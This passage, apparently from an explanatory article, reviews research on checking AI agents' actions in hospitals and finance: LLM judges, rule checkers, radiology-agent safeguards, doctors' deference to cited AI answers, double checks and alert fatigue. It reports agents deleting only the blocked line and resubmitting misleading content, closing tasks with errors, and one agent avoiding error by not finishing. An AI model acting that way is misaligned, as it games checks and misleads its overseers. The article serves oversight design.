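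Some judges noticed an error and approved the run anyway. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge acknowledged a contradiction between the reported value and the record. A developer could ask the judge to list every contradiction and have ordinary software block the action if it lists any. Ghafouri didn't test this, and it would probably raise more false alarms.

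MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 trained on medical material, scored lower as a judge than Gemma 3 and missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses. The other five judges flagged all nine.

### Combining judges with rules

Ghafouri also wrote a rule checker that compares a run with the full record. The table shows how many of the planted errors the checker caught and how many a majority of the six judges caught.

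| Error | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Order that ignores a laboratory result | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 70% | 35% |
| Order claimed but never placed | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
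| All errors | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the judges caught 97%. Adding rules helped much more than adding judges. The best single model scored 0.81, and combining all six raised that only to about 0.85, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

For every error except misreported values, either the rules or the judges caught all the cases. So the 3% that got past both, about 12 runs, must all be misreported values, and roughly a fifth of those errors still got through. This is a serious gap for agents whose main job is to report balances or test results.

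The 97% is also optimistic for two reasons. A run had to pass the rule checker to count as correct, so the test couldn't measure how often the checker wrongly stops good work. And the planted errors were all in the agent's actions, while the record was right. If the record is wrong, every reviewer that relies on it can approve the same error.

In 587 unaltered runs that the benchmark's own grader had passed, the checker flagged nine in which the agent correctly placed no order but had never looked up the result that justified this. Without that lookup, the agent could fail to place an order that another patient needs.

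Ghafouri estimates that if only 1% of runs contained an error, three quarters of the best judge's warnings would be false alarms.

### Documents that are plausible and wrong

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle a misleading source. Six agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, worked on 48 invented cases. They summarised findings and who had been told about them, drafted notes for meetings on cancer treatment, and updated the status of follow-up examinations. In a second version of 43 cases, an outside document contained a realistic false or misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

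Each agent worked through all the cases under three setups: with basic permissions only, with 11 added rules, and with the rules plus a model that checked the agent's statements. The rules checked where a statement came from by requiring that the cited document exist, be the current version, and belong to the right patient and examination. They also required that the record contain any event the agent claimed. The checking model could read every document available to the agent and judged whether those documents supported the statement.

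The researchers counted high-severity errors, which could have immediate consequences for a patient's care:

| Safeguards | Runs with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% |
| Rules | 16.7% |
| Rules and model checker | 13.2% |

The rules and the checker each lowered the error rate by about three percentage points. Together they lowered it by about six, or roughly a third of the errors. The effect of the rules alone is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 6.1 points to an increase of 0.5. These are averages over the six agents, and the effect wasn't clear for any one of them. The choice of agent mattered more. With only permissions in place, error rates ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3.

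In one case, a rule blocked an agent's summary of a scan because it cited a report from another examination. The scan had revealed a blood clot in a patient's lung, and nobody had recorded telling the treating doctor. The cited report, a chest X-ray report from the day before, mentioned a phone call about a different finding, fluid around the lung. The agent had added that finding to its summary and marked it as communicated, which could have led a reader to think that the doctor knew about the clot too. After the summary was blocked, the agent removed the statement and asked for someone to tell the doctor about the clot.

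The rules can't catch the error in the collapsed lung case, because the transfer letter exists, is current and belongs to the right patient. A statement that cites it passes even though the letter names the wrong side. Among the erroneous written statements in cases with a misleading document, 58% cited that document. Agents opened it in 83% of these runs, whether or not they then made a serious error, so most of them had read the misleading statement and failed to recognise it as wrong. Even with both safeguards, 17.4% of the misleading cases ended with a high-severity error. Using the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker for two of the agents brought no further reduction.

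The rules and checker blocked 595 actions, but only 191 of them (32%) would have caused an error. The unnecessary blocks didn't measurably reduce the number of completed tasks, because agents received the reason for each block and could revise their work twice. They would be a much greater burden if a person had to review every block. In one run, the safeguards blocked four correct drafts of a summary. The agent then asked for clarification and finished without saving any summary, so it avoided a serious error partly by not completing the task.

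A high-severity error remained in 24% of the runs with at least one correct block, for example because the agent deleted the line that triggered the block and resubmitted the rest of the misleading content. The reviewer therefore has to check the whole revised document.

Of the high-severity errors, 55% arose when the agent reported the task as complete, and the rest when it wrote the document. Eminovic and colleagues suggest having a person confirm before the agent closes a task.

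### When a citation persuades the reviewer

Reviewers often look for a source, but a source can also make them less careful. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. After answering, the doctor saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with passages from its sources, rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

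Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Some of the improvement may come from thinking about the question twice, since no group reconsidered the question without CORA.

How the doctors responded to advice depended strongly on whether they thought at least one passage supported it:

| Situation | No supporting passage | Supporting passage |
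|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted the advice | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor resisted the advice | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

It was reasonable for the doctors to rely on the passages, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting passage and on 65.8% of the others. The danger is the rare wrong answer with a passage that covers the right disease or drug but doesn't establish the claim. In 15 of 23 such cases, the doctor gave up a correct answer.

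The last row of the table is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't control which passages seemed supportive. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have rated them more generously. The figures show that perceived support and deference are correlated, but a trial that varied the passages would be needed to show that one causes the other.

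Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that warn when the search found little, show whether a source proves the answer or only concerns the same subject, and require an explicit check before someone changes an answer. The equivalent for an agent's tool data is to show the reviewer the original entry with its date. A link labelled "source: patient record" could make the reviewer trust the data without helping them check it.

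### Independent double checks

Hospitals have long asked a second nurse or pharmacist to check dangerous drugs. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, cites studies in which these checks caught up to 95% of errors. At that rate, if one dose in ten had an error, a check would reduce that to one in 200.

Independence means the second person works out the answer without knowing the first person's. Researchers call it a primed check when a nurse holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" because she has already told her colleague what to find.

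In practice, most checks are primed. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of them. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these and an independent one for 1.0%, or 36 doses. Among the doses that required a check, double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors. This result casts doubt on primed checks, but there were too few independent checks to show how well those work.

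The wider evidence on double checking is mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence that two people do better than one. Only one of the three good-quality studies showed a reduction in errors. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors made before the double check all reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these, the nurses discussed the incorrect step without noticing the error.

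Reviewers catch more errors when they are asked specific questions. In a simulation that ISMP cites, nurses doing a second check with a general checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, while those whose checklist told them to verify the patient's identifiers caught 80%. A person reviewing an agent's order will probably catch more errors if asked "Does the date of birth on the wristband match 4 March 1951?" than if given only an "Approve" button.

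A second person is more likely to catch a slip than an error with an outside cause, because two people seldom make the same mistake in a calculation but may both misread a confusing label.

ISMP describes a dose calculation for which the prescriber, the record software, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists all checked the patient's body surface area. Even with that many checks, there may be nobody who checks whether the chemotherapy is due that day. A company could make the same mistake if three people confirmed the amount of a payment and nobody confirmed the account.

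Each double check at the children's hospital took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that nurses skip checks because they are interrupted, have heavy workloads, have no colleague available, or believe the risk is low. They and ISMP both recommend reserving the checks for higher-risk situations.

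### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings after seeing too many of them. At a Saudi hospital in 2020, doctors overrode 6,551 of 7,098 warnings about drug interactions (92.2%), according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). This rate alone doesn't show how many warnings failed, because a doctor who overrides a warning may still act on it. The most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%).

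Doctors seem less likely to accept each alert when they receive more of them. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. If that rate held, doctors would accept the fifth alert about a quarter as often as the first (0.7⁴ = 0.24).

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. One is the effort of sorting useful alerts from useless ones during heavy work, which calls for fewer and clearer alerts. The other is growing used to a repeated alert, which calls for not showing it again after somebody has dealt with it.

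In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another purpose, so an alert about an agent's order should appear when someone has to decide on that order. Hospitals have also tried ranking alerts by severity and requiring a reason for overriding the most serious ones, but *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that these remedies have proved feasible only at single sites.

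### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer needs the value that determines the action, its source and as-of time, any conflicting value, and a list of what nobody has checked. The software should build that list from the log it keeps, because an agent's account of its checks may be wrong. The table applies this to three invented cases, two of which continue the earlier examples of the share split and the weight in pounds.

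| | Payment | Trade | Drug order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Send $84,000 to a supplier | Buy 9,000 shares for $900,000 | Give 770 mg at 5 mg per kilogram |
| Deciding value | Account ending 4417 | Current holding of 1,000 shares | Weight of 154 kg |
| Source and as-of time | Invoice emailed on Monday | Agent's record, Friday 16:00 | Patient record, today 08:10 |
| Conflict | The contract gives an account ending 0932 | The custodian showed 10,000 shares on Monday at 08:00 | Last month's weight was 70 kg |
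| Not checked | Whether the supplier changed banks | Whether the company split its shares | Today's weight on a second scale |
| Question for the reviewer | Call the number in the contract. Which account is the supplier's? | Find the company's notice. How many shares does the customer own? | Weigh the patient. What does the scale show? |

To answer each question, the reviewer has to find a fact outside the agent's answer. For the riskiest actions, the software can make the check more independent by requiring the reviewer to enter that fact before seeing the agent's value. For example, the nurse types in the weight from the scale, and the software compares it with the agent's value of 154. This follows the hospital guidance on double checks, but nobody has yet shown that it improves the review of agents' actions.

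Most of the measured evidence on these reviews comes from medicine, much of it from simulations, so applying it to finance is an inference. Many companies require a second person to approve large payments. If that person sees only the form the first person filled in, the approval is a primed check, and there is little reason to expect it to work better than primed checks do in hospitals.

### When to stop and ask

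The agents in Eminovic and colleagues' test had to request clarification when an important finding had no record of being communicated, when sources for a treatment meeting contradicted each other, or when the evidence for a follow-up step was missing. Similar rules suit other agents. When the software between an agent and its tools stops an action, for instance because two sources conflict or an earlier attempt may have succeeded, the agent should refer the open question to a person. It should also consult a person if the action depends on a fact missing from the record, or if the safeguards have rejected its revisions twice.

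An agent shouldn't ask a person about problems it can resolve itself, such as an expired price it can fetch again. If 1,000 reviews each took as long as the nurses' double checks, they would take 107 hours of staff time. Reviewing only the 50 riskiest actions would take just over five hours and let reviewers give each one more attention.

The question should go to someone who can find the answer. A radiologist can determine which lung has collapsed, but a clerk who approves the transfer letter because it looks official doesn't check whether it's correct. The agent shouldn't report the task as complete until it has the answer.

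The developer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. The payment and the trade can usually wait. At a daily volatility of 2%, a 15-minute delay typically changes the cost of the $900,000 order by about $3,500 in either direction, which is a small risk compared with buying 9,000 shares by mistake. A drug order may not be able to wait, because delayed treatment can harm the patient as much as a wrong dose can. The request therefore needs a deadline that suits the patient's condition, after which the software alerts another clinician who can act.
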